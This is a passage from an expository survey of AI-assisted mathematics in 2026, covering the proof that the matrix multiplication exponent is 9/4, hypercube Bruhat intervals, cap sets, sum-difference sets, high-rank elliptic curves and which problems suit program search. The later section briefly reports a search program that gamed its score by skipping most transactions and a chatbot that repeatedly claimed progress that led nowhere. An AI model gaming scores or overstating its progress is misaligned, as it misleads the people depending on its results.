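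In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) improved on the evolved program's bound at the same level, lowering it by 0.000018 to 2.37115924. It used the same starting tensor, about 213,000 parameters and a more conventional optimizer. The problem had been hard for gradient methods for two reasons. Rarely used pieces have almost no effect on the score, so the optimizer gets little guidance about them. The score also depends on the smallest of three totals at each of several stages, so raising one total does not help if another is smaller. Zadeh rescaled the parameters to address the first difficulty and added a separate step that balances the totals to address the second. A short program that uses exact fractions confirms the result.

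| Date | Bound on ω | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.479 | laser method, Strassen's tensor |
| 1990 | 2.375477 | laser method, Coppersmith–Winograd tensor |
| 2021 | 2.3728596 | same tensor, refined analysis |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | same tensor, fewer products lost when removing overlaps |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | the same, refined |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | the same, refined |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | the same, with gradient descent and AlphaEvolve |
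| September 24, 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI, polynomial multiplication |
| October 2, 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI, polynomial multiplication |
| October 6, 2026 | 2.37115924 | Zadeh, laser method |
| November 24, 2026 | exactly 2.25 | OpenAI, matching lower bound |

The dates for OpenAI's results are those on its preprints. It made the proof of 9/4 public on October 6, the date on Zadeh's paper. All the improvements between 1990 and August 2026 together lowered the bound by 0.0043. The proof of 9/4 lowered it by another 0.121, about 28 times as much. Ignoring constant factors, the August improvement halves the number of operations only when matrices have about 2^6170 rows, while the proof of 9/4 halves it again at about 300 rows.

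### Four multiplications and a bound of 2.321

OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4 takes 13 pages and relies on an abstract theory of tensors that Strassen developed in the 1980s. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues at LMU Munich, 2026) gives a simpler version of the proof, and includes a small example that already beats every bound from the laser method.

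Suppose we want to multiply three numbers x1, x2 and x3 by a fourth number y4, and also to compute x1y1 + x2y2 + x3y3. Doing this directly takes six multiplications. Instead, choose a tiny number ε and compute these four products:

x1(y4 + εy1), x2(y4 + εy2), x3(y4 + εy3) and (x1 + x2 + x3)y4.

The first three products approximate x1y4, x2y4 and x3y4, with errors that shrink with ε. Adding them and subtracting the fourth leaves ε(x1y1 + x2y2 + x3y3), and dividing by ε gives the sum we wanted. Four multiplications therefore approximate all four answers as closely as we like. In high powers of this computation, the overhead of removing the error becomes negligible. This is Strassen's tensor for n = 3, and its asymptotic rank is n + 1 = 4.

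The tensor contains two small matrix products: a column of three numbers times a single number, and a row of three times a column of three. Each has a volume of 3, where the volume is the number of multiplications the schoolbook method needs. The two products share the variables x1, x2 and x3. If they shared none, Schönhage's theorem would give 2 × 3^(ω/3) ≤ 4 and therefore ω ≤ 1.893, which is impossible because ω is at least 2. The question is how much the overlap weakens the bound on ω.

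The key step in OpenAI's proof answers it. If several matrix products share one of their three sets of variables but are independent in the other two, we may add their volumes before taking the power ω/3. In this example,

(3 + 3)^(ω/3) ≤ 4, so ω ≤ 3 log 4 / log 6, which is about 2.321.

Strassen had obtained 2.479 from the same family of tensors in 1986. The tensor and the amount of computation it requires were already known, so the whole improvement comes from a better rule for shared variables.

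### From polynomials to 9/4

The proof gets from 2.321 to 2.25 by applying this rule to polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes ab multiplications by the schoolbook method. But the product has only a + b − 1 coefficients, and asymptotically a + b − 1 multiplications are enough. A program can evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values at each point and reconstruct the product from the results.

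Polynomial multiplication is not itself a matrix product, so the proof has to measure how much matrix multiplication it contains. Write P(a, b) for this amount, on a scale where a matrix product counts as its volume. Strassen's tensor for n = 3 would score at least 6 on this scale. The amount cannot exceed the cost raised to the power 3/ω, which is the inequality of the last example turned around. Doğan and colleagues use the following facts:

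- P(1, b) = b, because multiplying a polynomial by a single number is a tiny matrix product. Also, P(a, b) = P(b, a).
- If a stays fixed, each extra coefficient in the other polynomial adds at most as much to P as the one before it.
- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3P(a, a), because the longer multiplication can be turned into three a by a multiplications that share one set of variables.

By the last fact, lengthening one polynomial from a to 4a − 1 coefficients adds at least 2P(a, a) to P in 3a − 1 steps, or about 2P(a, a)/(3a) per step on average. Earlier steps add at least as much as later ones, so the step that brought this polynomial to a coefficients also added at least that amount. Lengthening both polynomials from a − 1 to a coefficients takes one such step for each, so P(a, a) grows by a fraction of at least about 4/(3a), which is how fast a^(4/3) grows. The full argument shows that P(a,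 a) is at least a^(4/3).

The cost of multiplying these polynomials is 2a − 1, so

a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

For large a, this can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

The bound approaches 9/4 slowly. With a million coefficients, the last inequality gives only 2.363. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics OpenAI released in October, notes that OpenAI's argument also yields "no competitive finite matrix size".

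### Why the August search could not have reached 2.25

Dupont and colleagues' program chose among ways of splitting one tensor and scored them by the laser method's rules for counting what survives. A better optimizer would have found better probabilities, but the 2015 barrier of Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall limits the gain. Even a perfect search within the methods the barrier covers would have stopped at least 0.057 above the true value. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, also gives their stricter limit of 2.3725 for the analysis used at the time. Researchers got past that limit in 2023 by changing the analysis.

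The missing piece was the rule for shared variables, which no choice of probabilities could supply. The scoring program could not have rewarded a new rule either. If AlphaEvolve had proposed the tensor with a cost of four, a score based on the old rule would have rated it worse than the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. A scoring program could have used the new rule only after somebody had proved it.

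There is also no sign that OpenAI's proof built on the August search. According to *What the Machine Invented*, the tools the proof reuses include Strassen's theory, one of Bini's interpolation techniques and a standard exact sequence from algebra. The 2.371177 bound appears only as the previous record.

### Eight groups rework the proof

Doğan and colleagues report that by November 9, eight groups of mathematicians had simplified or extended the October proof, several of them working independently.

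OpenAI had proved the bound for complex numbers. Houxi Lü strengthened the rule for shared variables so that the argument works in every kind of arithmetic, including modulo 2. Filmus, who had helped prove the 2015 limits, recovered the bound without Strassen's abstract theory. Doğan and colleagues did the same and also wrote their own proof in Lean.

The original proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct any. Two of the groups showed how to construct them: Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and Rafael Pass, in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026). Pass generalizes the step that fits three polynomial multiplications into one and uses it to produce identities with integer coefficients, of the same kind as Strassen's table. Each identity multiplies v by v block matrices with r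 products, for some fixed v and r, and log r / log v can be as close to 9/4 as one likes.

Other groups worked on rectangular matrices. If one matrix is n by n^k and the other is n^k by n, their product has n² entries, and for small k computing it takes only about n² operations. OpenAI had shown that this holds for k up to 0.465. Amanov and colleagues, and separately Uznański, raised the limit to 1/2, so multiplying an n by √n matrix by a √n by n one takes little more work than writing down the answer. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses the new bounds to estimate when a recent algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, would become worth using.

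Amanov and colleagues also showed that the proof's ingredients, combined as the proof combines them, cannot give a bound below 9/4. Either a different argument would give a smaller bound, or 9/4 was the true value of the exponent.

This is much more follow-up than the August bound attracted, though the comparison is a little unfair because that bound was the record for only about two months before OpenAI's result made further work on it seem pointless.

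### Why no algorithm can beat 9/4

Before November 24, nobody could rule out that ω was 2. The best lower bounds on the number of multiplications needed to multiply matrices were constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and a constant factor does not affect the exponent. Many researchers expected the answer to be 2, though in 2021 Quanta Magazine wrote that opinions on this "boil down to a sense of how the world should be".

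OpenAI's 111-page preprint proves that the exponent ω is at least 9/4. Maier outlines the argument, which uses the seemingly unrelated problem of testing whether all the words in a list are different. The argument also uses tensor networks, which are computations built by connecting many small arrays. In this proof, each array involves at most three bits.

1. Sorting the list and comparing neighbors gives one network that performs the test.
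2. Suppose that some algorithm multiplies matrices with an exponent below 9/4. The proof shows how to use it to replace the network with a cheaper one that does the same job, and then to do this again and again.
3. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for these networks. Per bit of input, the cost must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them.
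4. Repeated compression would eventually bring the cost below this minimum, so no such algorithm exists.

Most of the preprint is about the second step. It assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the places where the network stores shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle. The critical case is a tripod, with three equal arms meeting at a point, and computing its value gives the ratio 9/4.

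In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes the shock of finally learning the value of ω, and that it is a simple fraction. Aaronson was even more shocked that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 at all. Aaronson had not expected this to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson had long been skeptical of colleagues who were sure that ω is 2, having seen no strong argument on either side.

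### What Lean covers

OpenAI also formalized the result in Lean. The Lean theorem covers programs that start from the matrix entries and constants and use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, with each operation counted as one step. Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity. The theorem establishes both the upper and lower bounds, showing that the smallest exponent such programs can achieve is 9/4 over every field, including the real numbers, the complex numbers and the integers modulo 2.

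The written theorem includes two things that the Lean version does not. It allows division, which matters little for the exponent because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite fields. It also gives a lower bound for each fixed size. The difference between the checked and unchecked parts is relevant because OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, in October after someone found a sign error.

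*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the site Go Check Yourself, reports an independent check completed on December 5. The site's team rebuilt the Lean proof of about 258,000 lines and checked it with two different programs. Both accepted it, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The written paper relies on two companion preprints for one of its theorems, but the Lean version proves that theorem from scratch.

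### A second result inside the proof

People are still working out what the proof contains. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found that one of its intermediate steps solves a different problem, open since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) relays their account from New Scientist. The lower bound for networks that test whether words are different also applies to Boolean circuits, which are built from simple logic gates and are a standard model of computation. For a list with n bits in total, the number of gates must grow faster than n, by at least a power of log n. Earlier lower bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to n, which was a long-standing barrier.

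OpenAI had not drawn attention to this consequence. Its Lean proof covered tensor networks but not ordinary circuits, so Go Check Yourself added the missing translation in Lean, showing that any circuit can be turned into a network of the same size up to a constant factor. The proof establishes that the power of log n is greater than zero but does not give its value.

Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the recent AI proofs. The October proof, by contrast, was short enough for eight groups to rework within weeks, and its main idea fits into an example with four multiplications. The November proof settles the question that motivated the field, but so far researchers have found less in it that they can use.

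### Small sizes are still open

Knowing that ω is 9/4 does little to determine how many products small matrices need. Any method that works on blocks must use at least n^(9/4) products for n by n matrices, because using fewer would give an exponent below 9/4. The preprint's bound for fixed sizes is half that, n^(9/4)/2, because it covers more methods, including those that assume ab = ba or use division.

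| Size | Entries in the answer | n^(9/4)/2, rounded up | n^(9/4), rounded up | Fewest products known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 by 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 4 by 4 | 16 | 12 | 23 | 48 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 19 | 38 | 93 |

For 4 by 4 matrices, the preprint's lower bound is 12 products, fewer than the 16 entries in the answer, each of which needs at least one product of its own. The bound exceeds n² only when n is above 16, and exceeds the older bound of 2.5n² only when n is above 625. For 3 by 3 matrices, even the stronger figure of 12 is well below the 19 products that mathematicians had already proved necessary.

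The upper bound does not help at these sizes either, because the new constructions need much larger blocks to get near 9/4. Whether 47 products are enough for 4 by 4 matrices over the complex numbers is therefore still a question for program search, though the answer can no longer add to what we know about ω.

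## From a found program to a theorem: cap sets and other problems

A search that finds a better object improves one number. It can also lead to a theorem if people read the program that builds the object, find a pattern, prove that it holds in general and then extend it. FunSearch's developers did part of this when they noticed a symmetry in one admissible set and used it to find larger sets. The most complete example so far concerns permutations, the orderings of the numbers 1 to n.

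### Hypercubes of permutations

The Bruhat order ranks permutations by how far they are out of order. Swapping two numbers so that the larger one comes first moves a permutation up, so 1234 is at the bottom and 4321 is at the top. An interval consists of two permutations, one above the other, and everything between them. Some intervals are hypercubes, which means that their 2^k permutations correspond to the settings of k independent switches, and turning a switch on moves up the order. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians ask how large k can be.

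The interval from 1324 to 4231 has four. It contains 16 of the 24 permutations of four numbers, namely those whose first two places hold one number from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4}. The switches are four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the first number larger than the second?
- Is the third number larger than the fourth?
- Does 2 come before 1?
- Does 4 come before 3?

Each combination of answers fits exactly one of the 16 permutations. Answering "no" four times gives 1324, and answering "yes" four times gives 4231.

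Small cases suggest that large hypercubes are rare. For permutations of seven numbers, 93 percent of the intervals that span three levels of the order are hypercubes. The share falls to 0.02 percent for intervals that span nine levels and to zero for those that span ten to twelve. The best general construction, from a thesis by Reading, gave about 1.5n switches, and a natural guess would have been that the number cannot grow much faster than n.

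*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how the team searched for larger hypercubes. A program's score was the average size of the hypercubes it produced for n from 10 to 50, so it had to work for many values of n to score well. The public version of FunSearch found much larger hypercubes than the team expected. An internal DeepMind version of AlphaEvolve then found an even better program overnight. It seemed to work for every n, but nobody knew why, and the team spent several days "decompiling" it into a form people could understand.

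They found a simple rule for the case where n is a power of 2. A permutation can be drawn as n dots on an n by n board, with one in each row and column. It belongs to the interval if, whenever the board is cut into n equal rectangles whose sides are powers of 2, every rectangle contains exactly one dot. For n = 4 the only shape that matters is the 2 by 2 square, and the rule gives the 16 permutations above. Researchers already knew such evenly spread permutations from Monte Carlo integration, which estimates quantities by sampling, but their definition has no obvious connection with the Bruhat order.

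The team proved that these permutations always form a hypercube, with (n/2) log₂ n switches. For n = 1,024 that is 5,120, compared with 1,534 from Reading's construction. No hypercube can have more than twice as many switches, so the proof also determines how fast the maximum grows, up to a constant factor. AlphaEvolve found the permutations for the sizes it was tested on, and people worked out the rule and proved the result.

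By the four signs of revival, this is a strong case except on the pace of work. The team notes that the literature on the question was small, so there was no long effort that had stalled. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) has already built on the result, giving a second proof and showing that certain geometric spaces attached to these intervals are towers of projective lines. The rule adds new understanding, and the theorem answers much of the original question. The theorem also has a consequence for cluster algebras, where people had initially thought that a related quantity could be at most n − 1.

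### Cap sets after 2.2202

FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 has proved harder to explain. Its discoverers wrote out exactly which vectors belong to it, but more than two years later Ellenberg, who worked on both projects, and his coauthors on the hypercube paper still had no satisfying explanation of why it is so large, and they say there may not be one. Nobody seems to have found a larger set in that dimension. Grace and Voloch still give 512 as the best known size in *Algebraic capsets* (2026). Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

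FunSearch's lower bound of 2.2202 on the growth constant was the record until 2025, when Zhai and colleagues improved it slightly with X-evolve, another system based on language models. Two more records followed in 2026, according to ZeHua Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, which contains the current one. In June, before either of the 2026 records, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved a theorem about the product construction in *Beating product constructions for linear equations over finite fields*.

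| Date | Lower bound | Source | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch | found the admissible set |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues | X-evolve found an admissible set with longer words |
| June 2026 | a gain in the 452nd decimal place | Hametner and Tyrrell | none mentioned |
| September 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund, in a public announcement | not known |
| November 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu | uses FunSearch's 512 vectors |

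The June theorem answers a question that Tyrrell had raised at a conference and Sean Eberhard had asked earlier. Could some cap set be so good that multiplying it by itself again and again gives the true growth constant? Hametner and Tyrrell proved that none is, in about a page:

1. Take a cap set A in dimension n and shift it so that it does not contain the zero vector. Let A₁ be all pairs (a, b) of its vectors, and let A₂ be all vectors (x + y, x − y) with x and y in A. Both are cap sets in dimension 2n with |A|² vectors.
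2. A vector from A₁ and one from A₂ never sum to zero. If they did, the first halves would give a + x + y = 0, so a, x and y would be equal because A is a cap set. The second halves would then give b = 0, which is not in A.
3. Now string together r blocks of length 2n. Make one block zero, fill every block before it from A₁ and every block after it from A₂. Do this for each of the r possible places of the zero block, and combine the results.

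No three distinct vectors from this union sum to zero. If their zero blocks are in three different places, then in the middle place one vector is zero and the other two have a block from A₁ and a block from A₂, which cannot cancel. If exactly two vectors have their zero blocks in the same place, the third is nonzero there, so the sum is nonzero there too. If all three have their zero blocks in the same place, they lie in an ordinary product of cap sets, which is itself a cap set.

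The union has r × |A|^(2r−2) vectors, while the plain product in the same dimension has |A|^(2r), so the union is larger once r exceeds |A|². Starting with the two vectors 1 and 2 in dimension 1 and taking r = 5 gives 1,280 vectors in dimension 10, compared with 1,024 from the product. For the enormous cap sets behind the record, r has to be so large that the gain is too small to notice in practice. The theorem establishes a limit on what products can achieve, which no search for a single set could have shown.

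### What Lu took from FunSearch

Lu's record uses a different construction, which starts from words whose positions are each either marked or ordinary. Filling in the positions of a word gives vectors, and the allowed entries are chosen so that two marked entries and one ordinary entry never sum to zero. The words are chosen so that any three that are not all the same have a position where exactly two are marked, so three vectors that sum to zero must come from the same word. In the simplest example, a marked position holds 0 and an ordinary one holds 1 or 2. The words of length 3 with two marked positions then give the vectors 100, 200, 010, 020, 001 and 002, which form a cap set.

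In the full construction, most positions hold a block of seven entries. Earlier constructions required the blocks at each position to form a cap set, but Lu allows some triples of blocks to sum to zero and removes the resulting problems later. The blocks come from FunSearch's 512 vectors. Deleting one particular entry from each vector makes 160 pairs of vectors identical. Those 160 shorter vectors, plus 22 others, are the marked blocks. The ordinary blocks are the 200 vectors that never sum to zero with two of the 160. Lu builds the words from a family of 352 sets that Paul Erdős and four coauthors published in 1997.

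Repeating the construction improves the lower bound further, because parts of it need large cap sets in high dimensions, and a better bound makes those parts larger. Nine rounds raise the bound from 2.22887 to 2.22921. The 512-vector set had seemed useless for the growth constant when FunSearch found it.

Lu provides scripts that check the arithmetic by repeating the final calculations with exact whole numbers, but no other mathematician appears to have confirmed the whole argument yet. If the argument is correct, the increase from 2.22175 to 2.2292 is slightly larger than Edel's in 2004 and more than three times FunSearch's.

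The upper bound of 2.7551 (often rounded up to 2.7552) comes from Ellenberg and Gijswijt's argument about polynomials, which covers every cap set at once, and not from any of these searches. Kovács (2026), in *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets in F_p^3*, reports only one improvement since, by a factor of √n in dimension n. That slightly lowers the limit on the size of a cap set in each dimension but does not change the upper bound on the growth constant.

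### Has the cap-set problem revived?

The lower bound rose three times in the 28 years up to 2022 and has risen four times since, including FunSearch's record. But X-evolve's gain was tiny, and it is unclear whether AI contributed to Naslund's, so the faster pace cannot all be attributed to FunSearch.

Lu's use of the 512 vectors is the best evidence that outsiders have built on what FunSearch found. *Equilateral-triangle-free sets in finite planes* (Cheong, Pham and Le, 2026) is weaker evidence. It uses cap sets to build large sets of points with no equilateral triangle in a p by p grid modulo a prime p. With FunSearch's bound of 2.2202, these sets have about p^1.452 points for some primes, compared with p^1.277 from an earlier construction. But the method works with any cap set, and Tyrrell's bound of 2.2180 would have given p^1.450, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the link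 with cap sets rather than from FunSearch. Lu's bound would raise the exponent to 1.459.

The June theorem and Lu's construction also contain new ideas, after a long period in which people mostly refined Edel's. Progress on the lower bound has resumed, with some help from FunSearch. But all the gains since Tyrrell's record have closed only about 2 percent of the gap between the lower and upper bounds, so the true growth constant is still almost as uncertain as before.

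### Sums and differences

A found object can also prompt new work that doesn't use it. The set {0, 1, 3} has six distinct sums of two members (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven distinct differences (the integers from −3 to 3). Sets tend to have more differences than sums because a + b equals b + a, while a − b and b − a usually differ. The exponent θ measures how far differences can outnumber sums in very large sets. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on θ from 1.14465 to 1.1584.

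A person beat this result within the month. Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, reached 1.173050, a slightly larger improvement over AlphaEvolve's result than AlphaEvolve had made over the previous one. Each set Gerbicz considered contains all lists of m whole numbers from 0 to B whose total is at most L. These sets can be far too large to write out. With m = 128, B = 1 and L = 64, the set already contains more than 10^38 lists. But a formula gives the exact number of lists, so a computer can compare choices of m, B and L without building a set. Gerbicz searched fewer than 900 combinations of m and B to find a good choice.

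In June, *Sums and differences of sets* (2025) improved the bound again. It replaced the search over whole numbers with a few dozen lines of code that numerically optimize a few continuous parameters.

Progress on the problem sped up after AlphaEvolve's result, and both papers present their results as improvements on it. AlphaEvolve gave them a result to beat, but neither construction is based on its set of 54,265 numbers. The new bounds advance the original question. They also suggest that AlphaEvolve searched among sets that were much too small because it had to list every member. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that later work had already improved some of AlphaEvolve's earlier results, and predicts more such improvements from methods guided by theory.

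### Elliptic curves of high rank

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. A line through two points whose coordinates are fractions usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few known points produce many others. The rank is roughly the number of starting points needed to produce them all. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Mathematicians can prove that a curve has rank at least 30 by listing 30 points and showing that none follows from the rest. A computer can show this by checking that a certain determinant is not zero.

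Noam Elkies set a record rank of 28 for an elliptic curve in 2006. He started with a family of curves, one for each fraction t, almost all of which have rank at least 17, and searched for values of t where the curve has additional independent points. At t = −9529/5471 the curve has 28 independent points. The record took another 18 years to reach 29. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, writes that until the summer of 2026 every known curve of rank above 24 came from the same surface.

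Elkies had announced the family without printing its equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He expected someone to reconstruct it as a difficult exercise, but nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein sent him an equation obtained with the AI models Claude and Grok. A day later, the first curve of rank at least 30 appeared in a public database. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell had found it with Claude, and they soon added one of rank at least 31. Elkies published the equation later that month, with proofs of the results announced in 2006.

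*Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* (Bischoff, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well. They had not revealed the method by late August. Elkies checked that their curves are not in the 2006 family, so Claude did more than search that family again. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from 29 to 32 with the technique Elkies pioneered. That is compatible with Elkies's finding if the searches used other families.

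According to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026), Ritik Jain and Samuel Li soon found several more curves of rank at least 31, and Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li then found one of rank at least 32. *Elliptic curves with torsion Z/5Z* (2026) also reports progress on a related problem. The researchers worked with Claude, following ideas of Jaswal, to construct a family of curves with a special kind of symmetry, and proved that infinitely many such curves have rank at least 5. A reader's suggestion led to a simpler proof of one of their theorems.

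Of the four cases, this one has the sharpest change of pace, with three records in about three months after only one in 18 years. It is weaker on new ideas. The technique is 20 years old, if Quanta Magazine is right, and nobody has published an insight from the new curves comparable to the rule for hypercubes. The records also don't help settle whether ranks have a limit, because a curve of rank 32 could exist either way. As of August 2026, the highest rank proved for infinitely many curves was still 19, in a theorem that Elkies announced in 2006.

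## Which features made these problems suitable

An elliptic curve of high rank, a large cap set and a short multiplication algorithm are all hard to find, but a computer can check any of them quickly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues designed FunSearch for problems like these. They say it works best when an efficient program can score candidates, the score shows how much better one candidate is than another, and people can write most of the program themselves and leave one part to evolve. Later evidence suggests that it also helps if the score is hard to cheat, good solutions have short descriptions, and everyone accepts the statement of the problem in advance.

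### What goes wrong without each condition

An evolutionary search checks so many candidates that each check has to be fast. At FunSearch's limit of 30 seconds per candidate, a million checks on 150 processors take at most 56 hours. A mathematician who needed a day for each check would take 2,700 years. Slow human checking is already a problem on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's problems. Bloom says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that people post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI wrote and checked, and that no human has read them or ever will. Some of these proofs may be correct, but the problems they address remain unsettled until somebody checks them.

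Evolution also needs a graded score to rank candidates that all fall short. In the logic problem MAX-SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, so satisfying 990 of 1,000 is better than satisfying 980. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought theorem proving was beyond FunSearch because they did not see how to give an unfinished proof such a score. A proof with one gap may be almost complete or beyond repair. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gowers describes the same difficulty in working with a chatbot. When it could not solve a problem, it often claimed to have reduced it to a narrower and more precise question. Gowers found these claims encouraging at first, but not after five in a row had led to no obvious progress.

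Evolving only a small part of a program keeps the language model's task manageable. Fixing the rest rules out some programs, but the model doesn't have to rewrite code that people already know how to write, where a single mistake can make the whole program useless. FunSearch's results got much worse when its developers removed the separate priority function. Isolating a small part matters less for AlphaEvolve, whose stronger models can rewrite a whole file.

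If a program can easily score well without solving the problem, the search favors programs that do so. AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program, for example, left out nearly all the transactions it was supposed to schedule.

Short descriptions matter because program search favors objects with a regular pattern, and the answers to some questions have no such pattern. Gowers gives an example from 1981. A normed space has a way of measuring length, and the points at distance at most 1 from the origin form a symmetric convex shape. Mathematicians knew that two such shapes in n dimensions can differ by at most n on a standard scale, but not whether any pair comes close to that limit. Gluskin took shapes with some corners in random directions and proved that two of them almost always differ by at least a fixed fraction of n. The proof covers nearly all the random choices at once, so Gluskin never had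 to find a particular pair with a pattern that a program could exploit.

A problem also needs an agreed statement, which is easy to overlook because mathematicians have usually settled it before a computer gets involved. For example, the dispute over whether AlphaEvolve set a record by multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 products was about which problem the algorithm solved, not whether it was correct. Erdős also stated some problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Google DeepMind then tested AlphaProof Nexus only on problems from Bloom's list that people had already written in formal logic.

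### Unreported failures and neglected problems

A list of conditions drawn from successes may be misleading, because people choose which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". For example, OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 without saying how many problems its model had tried. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of them. Individual failures rarely get attention, but Mitra (2026) reports one in *LLMs and Napkin Problems*. Encouraged by news of a famous AI proof, Mitra gave GPT-5.5 a couple of open problems from old papers on network algorithms, and it could not solve them.

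Some projects report how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine gives the figures for Google DeepMind's two projects, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives them for OpenAI's October release of 372 results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can verify any solution. Understanding AI reports how many of these AI had solved by about August.

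| Project | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team using Gemini, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4, plus 9 with forgotten solutions in the literature |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 |
| Epoch AI's open problems, all AI systems | 50 | 3 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 in full and 100 in special cases |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 Erdős problems | 2 |

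None of these projects shows full solutions to more than about 6 percent of its problems. The rates are hard to compare because the lists differ in difficulty. Bloom chose the 68 problems in the last row as the hardest and most interesting of 652 open ones. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, and the four other models tested solved none. Before this test, according to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

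Even published lists of open problems are selective. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that most are too easy or too hard to learn anything from. A mathematician has already judged the problems on a published list worth trying, so success rates on such lists probably overstate how well AI would do on arbitrary questions.

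A problem can also stay open for decades because nobody works on it, and the label "open" on a list means only that the list's editor does not know of a solution. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that an AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper. Of the 13 problems that the DeepMind-led team cleared up in January, nine already had solutions in print.

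Low expectations can have the same effect as neglect, as they did for 4 by 4 matrices before AlphaTensor. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, saw a similar effect with GPT-5.2, which made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got better results by making the problem sound easier than it was.

Neglect cannot explain all the successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, which favors the ones mathematicians care about. AI and people working with it had resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. Because the ranking includes unsolved problems, it also shows what share were resolved, which a list of successes cannot show, although it doesn't count failed attempts.

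Some problems that search has failed to solve meet nearly all the conditions. An algorithm for multiplying 3 by 3 matrices with 22 products would be easy to check, a numerical search has a graded error to reduce, and everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. Researchers have looked for one for decades without success, possibly because none exists. The six conditions therefore make a problem suitable for search but don't guarantee a solution.

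### A counterexample that no finite search could provide

Proof-writing models produce an argument instead of a high-scoring object. They are a good test of the list because they work without several of its conditions. The first major case was the unit distance problem. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, most points have four others at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Most points also have 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs.

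With better choices of distance, grids reach about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. This exponent falls toward 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

A program search could have looked for sets of 100 points with as many unit distances as possible, since that count is a graded score a computer can check. But no finite set could disprove the conjecture, which is about how the maximum count grows with the number of points. For cap sets, the product construction turns one finite set into a bound for all large dimensions. The natural equivalent for unit distances is to add every point of one set to every point of another, after a suitable rotation. This multiplies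 the numbers of points but only adds the average numbers of neighbors at unit distance, so repeating it gives about n log n unit-distance pairs, fewer than Erdős's grids.

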